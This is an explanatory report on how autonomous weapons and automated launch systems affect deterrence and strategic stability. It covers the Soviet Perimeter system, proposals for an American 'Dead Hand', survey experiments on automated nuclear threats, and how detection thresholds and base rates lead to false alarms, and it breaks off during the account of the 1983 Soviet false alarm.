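# Deterrence and Strategic Stability with Autonomous Weapons: Prediction Error, Signalling and Reliability

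## Deterrence, stability and what autonomous weapons do today

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect that the action will fail or bring it more harm than gain. States have long practised it, but most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when American and Soviet planners had to work out how two countries that could destroy each other might avoid doing so. The theorists assumed that people would make the threats, interpret the other side's moves and decide whether to fire.

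Armed forces now use software for parts of the work of deterrence. Some programs only sort radar returns or rank possible targets for an officer to review. Others control autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. This use of software puts in doubt two abilities that people used to provide, judging what the other side is doing and making threats that it believes.

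### The parts of a deterrent threat

Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, starts from the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke's definition of deterrence as persuading an opponent that the costs and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. A state can do this in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as strikes on an invader's refineries or cities even if the invasion succeeds. Deterrence by denial persuades the opponent that the action would probably fail, as when mines and air defences make a landing force unlikely to advance beyond the beach.

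Autonomous weapons can deter by denial or by punishment. Cheap drones that guard a strait are a means of denial, and a system that would launch a return strike is a means of punishment. Denial works if the opponent believes the weapons will function. Punishment also requires the opponent to believe that the defender will retaliate once the damage is done, even though retaliating may only make things worse.

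A threat of either kind depends on capability (the means to carry it out), credibility (how likely the opponent thinks the defender is to carry it out) and assurance (the promise not to carry it out if the opponent complies). Assurance is the easiest to forget. The economist Thomas Schelling, author of *Arms and Influence* (1966), observed that "stop or I shoot" also contains a promise not to shoot those who stop. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. An autonomous weapon therefore undermines deterrence if it fires on an opponent who has held back, just as it does if it fails to fire on one who attacks.

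States do not all mean the same thing by deterrence. American strategists usually separate deterrence, which keeps an opponent from doing something, from compellence, which makes it do something or stop. According to Sacks, Chinese military writers tend to merge the two, and some treat a limited use of force as a deterrent because it demonstrates what would follow. American leaders could therefore mistake a strike that China meant as a warning for the start of a war.

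### Strategic stability and the three kinds of escalation

In its narrow sense, strategic stability concerns nuclear weapons. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, gives it two conditions: neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis, which specialists call crisis stability, and neither has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces, which they call arms race stability.

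The first condition depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Suppose two rivals keep all their missiles in places the other can hit. Whoever fires first may destroy the other's whole force, and each knows that the other knows this. In a crisis, even a government that wants peace has a reason to fire before it loses the chance. Missiles on submarines that nobody can find remove that reason, because they would survive an attack and could still be used to retaliate.

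The broad sense of strategic stability is not restricted to nuclear first strikes. *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, from New Paradigms Forum, argues that the nuclear definition is too narrow, a view its author has long held. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, begins with first-strike stability but adopts a wider definition, a situation in which no country needs to start or escalate a war unless it does so deliberately. This definition allows for deliberate war but excludes a war that the two sides enter unintentionally.

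The broad sense applies to most autonomous weapons, since a swarm of small drones cannot disarm a nuclear power. The narrow sense still matters for surveillance. Horowitz describes how drones could keep mobile missile launchers under constant watch, and how sensors in a chokepoint such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could report each passing submarine. Even unarmed, these machines would give the state being watched reason to doubt that its second-strike forces would survive. Horowitz argues that states with such doubts are the most likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

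Escalation is an increase in the scale or intensity of a conflict, and it can be accidental, inadvertent or deliberate. Accidental escalation results from an act nobody intended, as when a border drone's navigation software fails and the drone strays across the border and fires on a guard post. In inadvertent escalation, a state does what it meant to do, but the other side reads the act as more hostile than it was. For example, a government might send unarmed drones along a rival's coast to monitor shipping, unaware that the rival has dispersed its missile launchers there and will mistake the flights for scouting before an attack. In deliberate escalation, a state chooses to escalate, as when a government orders drones to attack an airfield far behind the front and accepts that the war will widen.

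A drone may also work exactly as built and still mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. If it then attacks, that counts as an accident, because nobody chose to attack an ambulance. The mistake is a prediction error, a machine's wrong judgement about what something is or what an opponent is about to do. Prediction errors include false positives, which report an attack that is not happening, and false negatives, which miss a real one. The government under attack has a harder task than the analyst who classifies these cases afterwards, because it sees a burning guard post and has to guess whether a fault, a misunderstanding or an order caused it.

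### The human's position and the machine's task

Military writers describe human control by where a person stands relative to the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks without anyone approving or supervising it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. These are working terms that states have not agreed on as legal classes, as Outlook India noted in *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

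The line between the first category and the other two depends on who selects the target. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as such a group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a missile to look for tanks, rather than to attack a particular formation, has therefore left the choice of target to the software.

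Which category a weapon falls into depends on its settings and its owner's rules as well as its engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril. It can complete an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator in practice still makes the final decision on each target. The same aircraft could therefore fall into any of the three categories, and an opponent who studied it from outside could not tell which.

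The human's position can also differ from one task to the next, and at least five tasks are open to automation.

Horowitz expects AI to attract militaries for early warning because it could recognise missile launches faster. He sees a particular weakness in this use, because developers would have to train the AI on simulated data in the absence of a dataset of real nuclear attacks. Older software without machine learning has already failed at this task, most famously in the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

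Press accounts describe Israel's Lavender and The Gospel as target-selection systems that generate and rank targets for a human to approve. The Israeli military disputes this and describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Engagement is the attack itself. Advice to leaders comes from programs that combine incoming reports and propose courses of action, which Scale AI markets as part of "agentic warfare". Just Security points out that it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions apply to these programs, since they shape the use of force but aren't weapons.

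The last task is launching nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union partly automated this with its Perimeter system. The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Writers sometimes use "algorithmic deterrence" as a loose label for deterrence in which software makes or shapes the decision to detect, judge or answer an attack. The label covers arguments about both missile warning and quadcopters, and the evidence for the two is very uneven. The nuclear theory is rich, but Horowitz concedes that researchers lack the evidence to assess the effect of AI empirically, because states have barely begun to integrate it. There is plenty of experience with conventional weapons, but nearly all of it comes from armies already at war. That experience can help researchers measure how often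 a drone finds its target, but it is much less useful for judging whether the drone's existence would have kept an enemy from attacking.

### What armed forces use in late 2026

The oldest autonomous weapons in regular service are defensive. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx gun since 1980. In automatic mode, the gun's radar detects an incoming missile, and its computer tracks the missile and opens fire, because a sailor would be too slow. The Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode. The US Department of Defense exempts supervised systems from its special senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack and target objects rather than people. A few offensive weapons are nearly as old. Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s.

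The war in Ukraine has made a more limited form of autonomy common. An operator finds and designates a target, and software on the drone keeps it locked on for the final stretch. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, and under the definitions above these drones are semi-autonomous. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* traces the practice to jamming, which brings down many radio-controlled drones before they reach their targets. A drone that needs no radio link avoids this problem. Dozens of Ukrainian units fly a model whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Its maker, The Fourth Law, sells the guidance module from $150 and says that it raises hit rates two to five times. Ukraine's defence ministry reported in September that successful strikes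 with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and insisted that a human makes the decision to use the technology.

A drone that apparently selected its own final target struck Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators had sent about six small fixed-wing Molniya drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, and Meduza's summary of it, *NYT* (2026), explains why Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and forensic investigators think that no human picked the final target. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside, a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars.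 The contents were not encrypted, so the specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that showed what kinds of object the makers had trained the drones to attack. They believe the drone that hit the building was heading for the station's propane tanks.

The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The evidence that the drone selected its own target comes from the code, which Ukrainian specialists examined and described. They belong to one side of the war, and although the Times's reporters photographed the modules in two other wrecked drones, the wreck of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. If the account is right, the drone clearly counts as autonomous under the Pentagon's test. Operators chose the petrol station, but "propane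 tanks" is a class of object, so the software selected the specific target. It is less clear that the software misjudged anything. According to Hindustan Times, the drone missed what it was aiming at, which is a failure of accuracy, and the software may still have recognised the target correctly.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Her claim is limited to documented killings of civilians by Russian drones, and there are earlier candidates for the first autonomous attack on people. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link, though the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly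 Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 in which drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight, but this has not been confirmed.

Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. Russia now sends AI-equipped drones against Kyiv as well as Zaporizhzhia, according to the military analyst Rob Lee, whom UNN cited in *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). Lee adds that these drones still make a significant number of errors in recognising targets.

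The United States has not said whether it possesses offensive autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy does not prohibit them, contrary to many news reports. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive that contains these rules. The Air Force has ordered two types of uncrewed jet into production to fly alongside its fighters, with more than 150 planned by the end of the decade. It describes the first deliveries as semi-autonomous. A new Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal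 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

American doctrine is also changing. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting principles without announcing the change, Bloomberg News reported in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop, and says the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

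## How handing a decision to a machine changes a threat

Any threat of punishment raises doubt about whether the defender would retaliate once the damage is done. This doubt is greatest with nuclear weapons, because an attacker that still has missiles in reserve can answer retaliation with a second, worse strike. An opponent who foresees this may decide that the threat is a bluff.

It is harder to make a threat credible when it protects someone else. French President Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris. It is harder still when a state uses nuclear threats to take territory. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who concluded from statistics and case studies that nuclear blackmail fails because its targets do not believe the threat. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent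 troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

### Chicken and the threat that leaves something to chance

Theorists often describe such a confrontation as a game of chicken. Two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each pair gives A's result and then B's.

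| | B swerves | B drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

Each driver should swerve if they expect the other to drive on, since losing face is better than dying, and drive on if they expect the other to swerve. Now suppose A pulls out the steering wheel and throws it from the window. A can no longer swerve, so B has to choose between −1 for swerving and −100 for crashing. B swerves, so A has gained by giving up an option. This works only if B sees the wheel fly out while B can still steer. If both drivers try it at once, both die.

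Political scientists call this tying one's hands. Few leaders can do it so completely, and Schelling suggested a weaker version that he called the "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), a preprint of the same research, retells his example of two mountaineers roped together. One wants something from the other and threatens to jump. The threat is hard to believe, because both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in before that happens, even without believing that the first would jump on purpose.

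The numbers in the table show that even a small risk of war can deter. Suppose a government gains 1 by crossing a rival's red line safely and loses 100 if crossing it leads to nuclear war. If *p* is the probability of war, crossing is worthwhile only while (1 − *p*) × 1 is greater than *p* × 100, so *p* must be below about 1%. A leader who could not credibly threaten certain war might still credibly threaten a 2% chance of it. The risk must also be lower if the government holds back, because deterrence still requires assurance.

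Leaders can move closer to nuclear war by staking their reputation on a public threat, putting their missiles on high alert or letting commanders in the field decide when to fire. As Schwartz and Horowitz point out, somebody still has to choose to launch, and that person has the same reasons to hesitate. A computer takes the consequences of a nuclear war into account only if its designers program it to. The political scientist Dan Reiter calls handing a threat to a computer perhaps the most extreme way to tie one's hands, since the computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

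People still have to design such a system and switch it on, and they may be able to switch it off. A leader who could cancel the launch and doesn't has in effect chosen it, so an automated threat with an easy override commits the leader only weakly. Removing the override would strengthen the commitment, but the leader could not then stop a launch that began by mistake.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

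The Soviet Union came closest to building a machine of this kind. Its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a reply. American presidents had the same fear about Washington, so several of them gave generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. According to Blair (2014), a specialist in nuclear command, Soviet leaders would not consider this because delegating launch authority was unacceptable in a political system based on central control. Instead, they automated retaliation with a system called Perimeter, which became better known as the Dead Hand.

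Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together how the system worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff, the country's highest military command, sends a message to a radio bunker near Moscow. The message includes part of the codes that normally prevent crews from launching without permission, so the bunker can act without further orders. Instruments there monitor the link to the General Staff and detect nuclear explosions nearby. If the link breaks and explosions occur, the equipment composes a launch order and transmits it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away. Rockets carrying radio transmitters then take off by themselves and broadcast the order for about half an hour as they fly over the country's missile fields. The missiles below launch without any action by their crews.

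On 13 November 1984, American intelligence watched a rehearsal in which a command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan. The missile then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. The rehearsal showed that the rockets could pass on an order, but because no nuclear weapon had exploded, it could not show whether instruments or people would have given that order in a real war.

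Two Soviet witnesses disagree about whether their country's missile forces had a system that could be triggered without a human. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews with Cold War planners prepared for the Pentagon, includes both accounts. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that the system was in place and that a combination of light, radioactivity and air pressure would set it off without anyone pushing a button. Nine months later the missile engineer Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice and it "was never realized". Hines and colleagues worked from notes in both interviews, so there is no transcript to check.

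Blair's account falls between the two. He describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while machines do the rest. Later writers give people a larger part. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the sensors and the broken link only transfer launch authority to a relatively junior official in a protected bunker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) puts three officers in the bunker, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button. These accounts agree that a human remained involved, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because several rely on one article that Nicholas Thompson published in *Wired* in 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* traces that article to an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the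 missile forces and the General Staff.

Whether the crew had a real choice determines what kind of precedent Perimeter sets. If they had none, the Soviet Union handed a nuclear threat to a machine. If they could refuse, the threat depended on a few officers, and the machine only determined when they would receive the authority to launch. An American planner would then have had to guess what those officers would do after Moscow had been destroyed. Korobushin and Blair do agree that senior commanders had to activate the system and would do so only in a crisis.

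The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, which was an obvious flaw in a way of tying hands. The same mistake is the central joke of *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film about a doomsday machine that nobody has announced. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), grants that Soviet officials were secretive and feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system. But he thinks the more important reason for the silence is that the Soviets also built Perimeter "to deter themselves". A leader who trusts that retaliation will happen anyway can wait when a warning is ambiguous. Zheleznyakov, one of Thompson's sources, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the aim was to calm the "hotheads" who might otherwise launch too soon.

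The system could serve this second purpose even if the enemy knew nothing about it, and would make a crisis safer by doing so. The evidence for this purpose is mainly the recollections of people who had been part of the Soviet military world. Surikov's testimony gives it some indirect support. He said that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their forces could absorb a first strike and still respond, and therefore preferred to strike first. Leaders with such doubts would have found a guarantee of retaliation useful.

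The guarantee also created a risk of accidental nuclear war. RAND lists a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main ways an unintended nuclear war could start. Blair thought it was impossible to know how likely an accidental launch was, but that it was clearly more likely in a crisis, which is when commanders would switch the system on.

Perimeter may still be in service. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, said that it works and that Russia has improved it, according to the blog Russian Defense Policy. He added that it could launch only the few missiles that would survive a first strike.

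### The proposal for an American version

The United States never built an equivalent. Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that it might have to, because the president had less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States in the 1950s. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them.

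Lowther and McGiffin saw three options that did not involve AI. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack and decide afterwards how to respond. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. They thought all three had serious drawbacks and offered AI as a fourth option. The president would decide in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and software would detect the attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They noted that this went well beyond Perimeter, since the software would assess the attack and select the response itself.

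Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president that choice when an attack came. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response. Several algorithms of different design would perform each function, and a human would step in if their outputs differed. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary. This would be like throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, and Lowther and McGiffin, unlike the Soviets, wanted the adversary to know about it.

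Critics mostly objected to the danger of error. Tom Nichols, then a professor at the US Naval War College, warned that a system without humans might launch by accident and start a war that nobody wanted, the Bulletin reported. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, writing in War on the Rocks in 2024, drew on the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction partly because the computer showed too few missiles for a real attack. His judgment relied on knowledge of how wars begin, context that AI systems often lack. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener complained that the original proposal was too vague to assess technically. Support for full automation is rare even among AI optimists. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, still want a human in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons.

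Requiring several algorithms to agree answers part of this criticism, because a fault in one could not cause a launch by itself. It offers less protection if they all learned from the same simulated attacks and miss the same things. The American design would also act on weaker evidence than Perimeter did. Perimeter required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership, whereas the automatic mode would respond to missiles still in the air. False alarms like the one in 1983 occur at that earlier stage.

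Lowther and McGiffin's own first option shows a further weakness in the argument about time. A president has only minutes to decide only when waiting would mean losing the ability to retaliate, so the deadline disappears if enough missiles would survive an attack. Lowther and McGiffin object that this option means accepting many American deaths in the first strike, but a faster launch would not stop missiles already in flight. Their stronger objection is that the attack might kill the leadership and cut its communications, which is the problem Perimeter was built to solve. A system that waited for the same evidence as Perimeter would address that problem with less risk than one that fired on warning.

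### Testing an automated threat on voters and politicians

Nobody can observe how governments respond to automated nuclear threats, because no government has openly made one. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore ran three experiments in the United Kingdom, registering their predictions in advance. Participants read about a hypothetical crisis in 2030. In this scenario, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, which Britain must help defend as a fellow NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

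In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, he has announced that a computer will make the final decision, and that Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and how likely it was to launch by mistake even if NATO held back. They also said whether Britain should join in crossing the line.

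The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the public, each of whom read only one of the two versions. The second, in February 2024, used about 1,060 and dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. For the third, in October 2024, the polling company YouGov recruited 117 Members of Parliament. Each MP read both versions, in random order, because there were so few MPs in the sample. The table shows how answers changed when the threat was automated.

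| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of accidental launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public | up 12.3 points | lower | up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public | higher | lower, but not significantly | higher |
| 117 MPs | no significant change (38.5% to 39.1%) | down about 9 points | no significant change (26.3% to 28.2%) |

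In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin would decide. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending, but it did neither. They suspect that any open nuclear threat alarmed people so much that automation could add little.

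The MPs thought an automated launch was no more likely than one ordered by Putin, but they were less willing to risk it. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The first is that an MP might give the same best guess for both threats but feel less sure of it when a computer is involved, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with it. Since nuclear war could result, that doubt could be enough to favour backing down. The second is that MPs may have thought voters would forgive a retreat more easily if it could be blamed on an unprecedented machine.

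The experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right. Each MP gave a single estimate of the risk without saying how confident they were, and the researchers did not ask how voters would react. The difference matters because political cover has little to do with tied hands. If political cover is the right explanation, automation made the threat more effective by giving its targets an excuse, and the MPs' behaviour does not show that they found the threat more credible.

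The finding about MPs is also small. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people, and the figure comes from reducing a seven-point scale to yes or no. On the full scale, the average answer moved by 0.18 of a point. The preprint and the journal article both report the nine points, but the preprint puts the probability of seeing such a difference by chance at about 1% and the journal article at about 2%. The article also rounds both of the MPs' estimates of nuclear use to about 39%.

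*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, reports that automation raised the public's estimate of nuclear use by more than 13 points, whereas the journal article reports 12.3. The higher figure may come from the second experiment, since the article for a wider audience mentions a sample of over 1,000.

The preprint compares the effect of automating the nuclear threat with the effect of making it explicit, a comparison that the journal article moved to its appendix. MPs also read a version in which Putin warned NATO without mentioning nuclear weapons. Making the nuclear threat explicit, with Putin still in control, moved their views on crossing the line by 0.39 of a point, about twice as much as then automating it did.

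The results are also harder to apply to a real crisis because both versions told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that the system was switched on. A real government might have only Putin's word for it, and a state that gains from such a claim has an incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this problem but argue that a reasonable chance that the system exists may be enough to make an opponent consider backing down. The payoffs in a game of chicken make this plausible, but their experiments do not test it, since no participant had to judge whether the claim was true.

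The evidence applies only partly to conventional weapons. Automation adds most to a threat when a leader would otherwise be reluctant to carry it out. A government defending its coast with drones usually isn't reluctant, because sinking a landing craft is not suicidal. The logic could still apply to a small provocation that a government might prefer to ignore, such as a patrol boat crossing a disputed line. An autonomous battery set to fire on any vessel that crosses would remove that option. Schwartz and Horowitz leave it to future research to determine whether an opponent would find that threat more believable.

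### Which states have a reason to automate

Horowitz argues that states unsure of their second-strike capability have the most reason to take risks with AI. This applies directly to launch systems, because a state that expects to lose its leaders and communications in the first minutes of a war cannot rely on anyone to give the order to launch. Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in 2019 that automation would make it harder for a first strike to prevent retaliation. In their article on Armageddon, Schwartz and Horowitz add that AI may speed up conventional war so much that a weaker state fears sudden defeat, and might automate its nuclear forces before the enemy can reach its leaders.

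A state that fears losing its leaders wants to make sure it can retaliate, whereas Putin in the Estonia scenario already can and wants NATO to believe he would. The experiments test only the second motive, although the first has better historical support because it led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. Submarines and mobile missiles that can survive an attack would reduce the need for automation in a state that fears losing its leaders, but they would not discourage a state already confident that it can retaliate from using automation as blackmail.

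Leaders' reluctance to give up control works against both motives. Schwartz and Horowitz expect that most leaders would not take so extreme a step. If Surikov's account is right, the Soviet high command rejected an automatic trigger it could have had, at a time when it feared an American first strike. Blair's history complicates this, because the same wish for control that makes leaders distrust a machine can make them distrust their generals even more. Moscow would not share launch authority with its officers, as Washington could, so it had fewer alternatives to a machine. A government that fears both a first strike and its own army therefore has the strongest reason to automate, and Schwartz and Horowitz think opponents would be more inclined to believe such a government if it claimed to have done so.

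## How autonomous systems misjudge what they see

A state that lets software carry out a threat also relies on software to recognise the event that should trigger it. Perimeter had to recognise a nuclear explosion, and an autonomous coastal battery would have to tell a landing craft from a fishing boat. The threat would fail if the software missed the event, and a false detection would break the state's assurance that it will not carry out the threat unless the event happens.

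### From the camera to the dive

Ukraine's long-range strike drones show how an autonomous system identifies a target. In the last phase of flight, software on the drone searches live video for visual patterns it has learned to associate with military equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). When it recognises a valid target, it attaches a tracking marker, locks on and steers the drone into a dive. Errors can enter this process at five points.

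A camera records a grid of brightness and colour values. Smoke, glare or a bad angle can remove the details that distinguish one kind of vehicle from another, and later processing cannot restore them.

The next step is classification. Developers show the software a very large number of labelled pictures, and it learns which colours, textures and patterns go with which label, as the Belgian robotics specialist Geert De Cubber explains in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Nobody gives it a definition of a truck, so it may come to identify military trucks by their forest-green paint, or by the letter Z that Russian forces put on their vehicles. It could then mistake a farmer's green lorry for a military truck, or miss an army truck that has been repainted.

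The classifier then produces a confidence score, such as 0.87 for "military truck". This score can be read as a probability only if about 87% of the objects that receive it turn out to be military trucks. Developers can check this on test images, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. In unfamiliar conditions, a high score may be very weak evidence that the label is correct. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that false data can lead neural networks, the technology behind most image recognition, to give wrong answers with high confidence.

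A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the designers set it at 0.8, the drone attacks when the score is 0.87 and keeps looking when it is 0.75. In the last step, engagement, the drone has to hit the object it has chosen. It can fail here even if every earlier step went well, as apparently happened in the Zaporizhzhia strike.

### Where to set the threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold for identifying targets catches more real targets but also flags more harmless objects. For a given detector, designers can reduce these false positives only by accepting more false negatives, or missed targets, so they have to decide which error is worse.

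Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile, *M* the harm from ignoring a hostile object and *W* the harm from attacking a harmless one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *W* from attacking and *p* × *M* from holding fire, so attacking is the better choice only if *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). If a warship's captain thinks that ignoring an incoming missile is ten times as bad as shooting at something harmless, the gun should fire at any object with more than about a 9% chance of being hostile. On a quiet border, where a wrongful killing might be nine times as bad as letting an intruder pass, the threshold is 90%.

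The same reasoning applies to nuclear warning. A country with a secure second-strike capability loses less by missing the start of an attack, so it can set a high threshold for treating a reading as an attack. Horowitz and colleagues cite the China specialist Lora Saalman, who found that American officials worry most about false positives, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a sudden attack on their nuclear forces. Two rivals with identical sensors could react very differently to the same reading, and neither could see the other's threshold.

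### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one event in 100,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events. Out of ten million events, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

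An obvious remedy is to require a second detector to agree. The table shows the effect if the second detector is as accurate as the first. The figures are invented, and each row covers the same ten million events.

| Arrangement | Attacks reported | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One detector | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two detectors with independent errors | 98 | about 10 | about 91% |
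| Two detectors, where the second repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms | about 98 | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| Two detectors with the same errors | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |

The detector is 990 times as likely to raise an alarm during an attack as during a harmless event (99% divided by 0.1%). One alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. An alarm from a second detector multiplies the odds by 990 again, to almost ten to one, if its errors are independent of the first's, but adds no information if it always makes the same errors. The third row shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when the detectors share some of their errors. Requiring both alarms also means that even an independent pair misses about two attacks in every hundred, instead of one.

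These numbers matter much more for nuclear warning than for a drone at the front. If half the trucks on a supply road are military, an alarm from the same detector is right about 99.9% of the time, because targets are common there. If an army moved its drones from that road to a peacetime border, a much larger share of their alarms would be false.

### The false alarm of 1983

In 1983 the Soviet Union brought a new satellite warning system into service. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which left leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do. Satellites that could detect a missile's hot exhaust at launch might extend this to 30 minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow where staff had to validate any satellite warning before passing it on.

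Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren sounded there and a red screen flashed the word "launch". The computer reported one American missile at first and eventually five, and it gave the warning its highest level of confidence.

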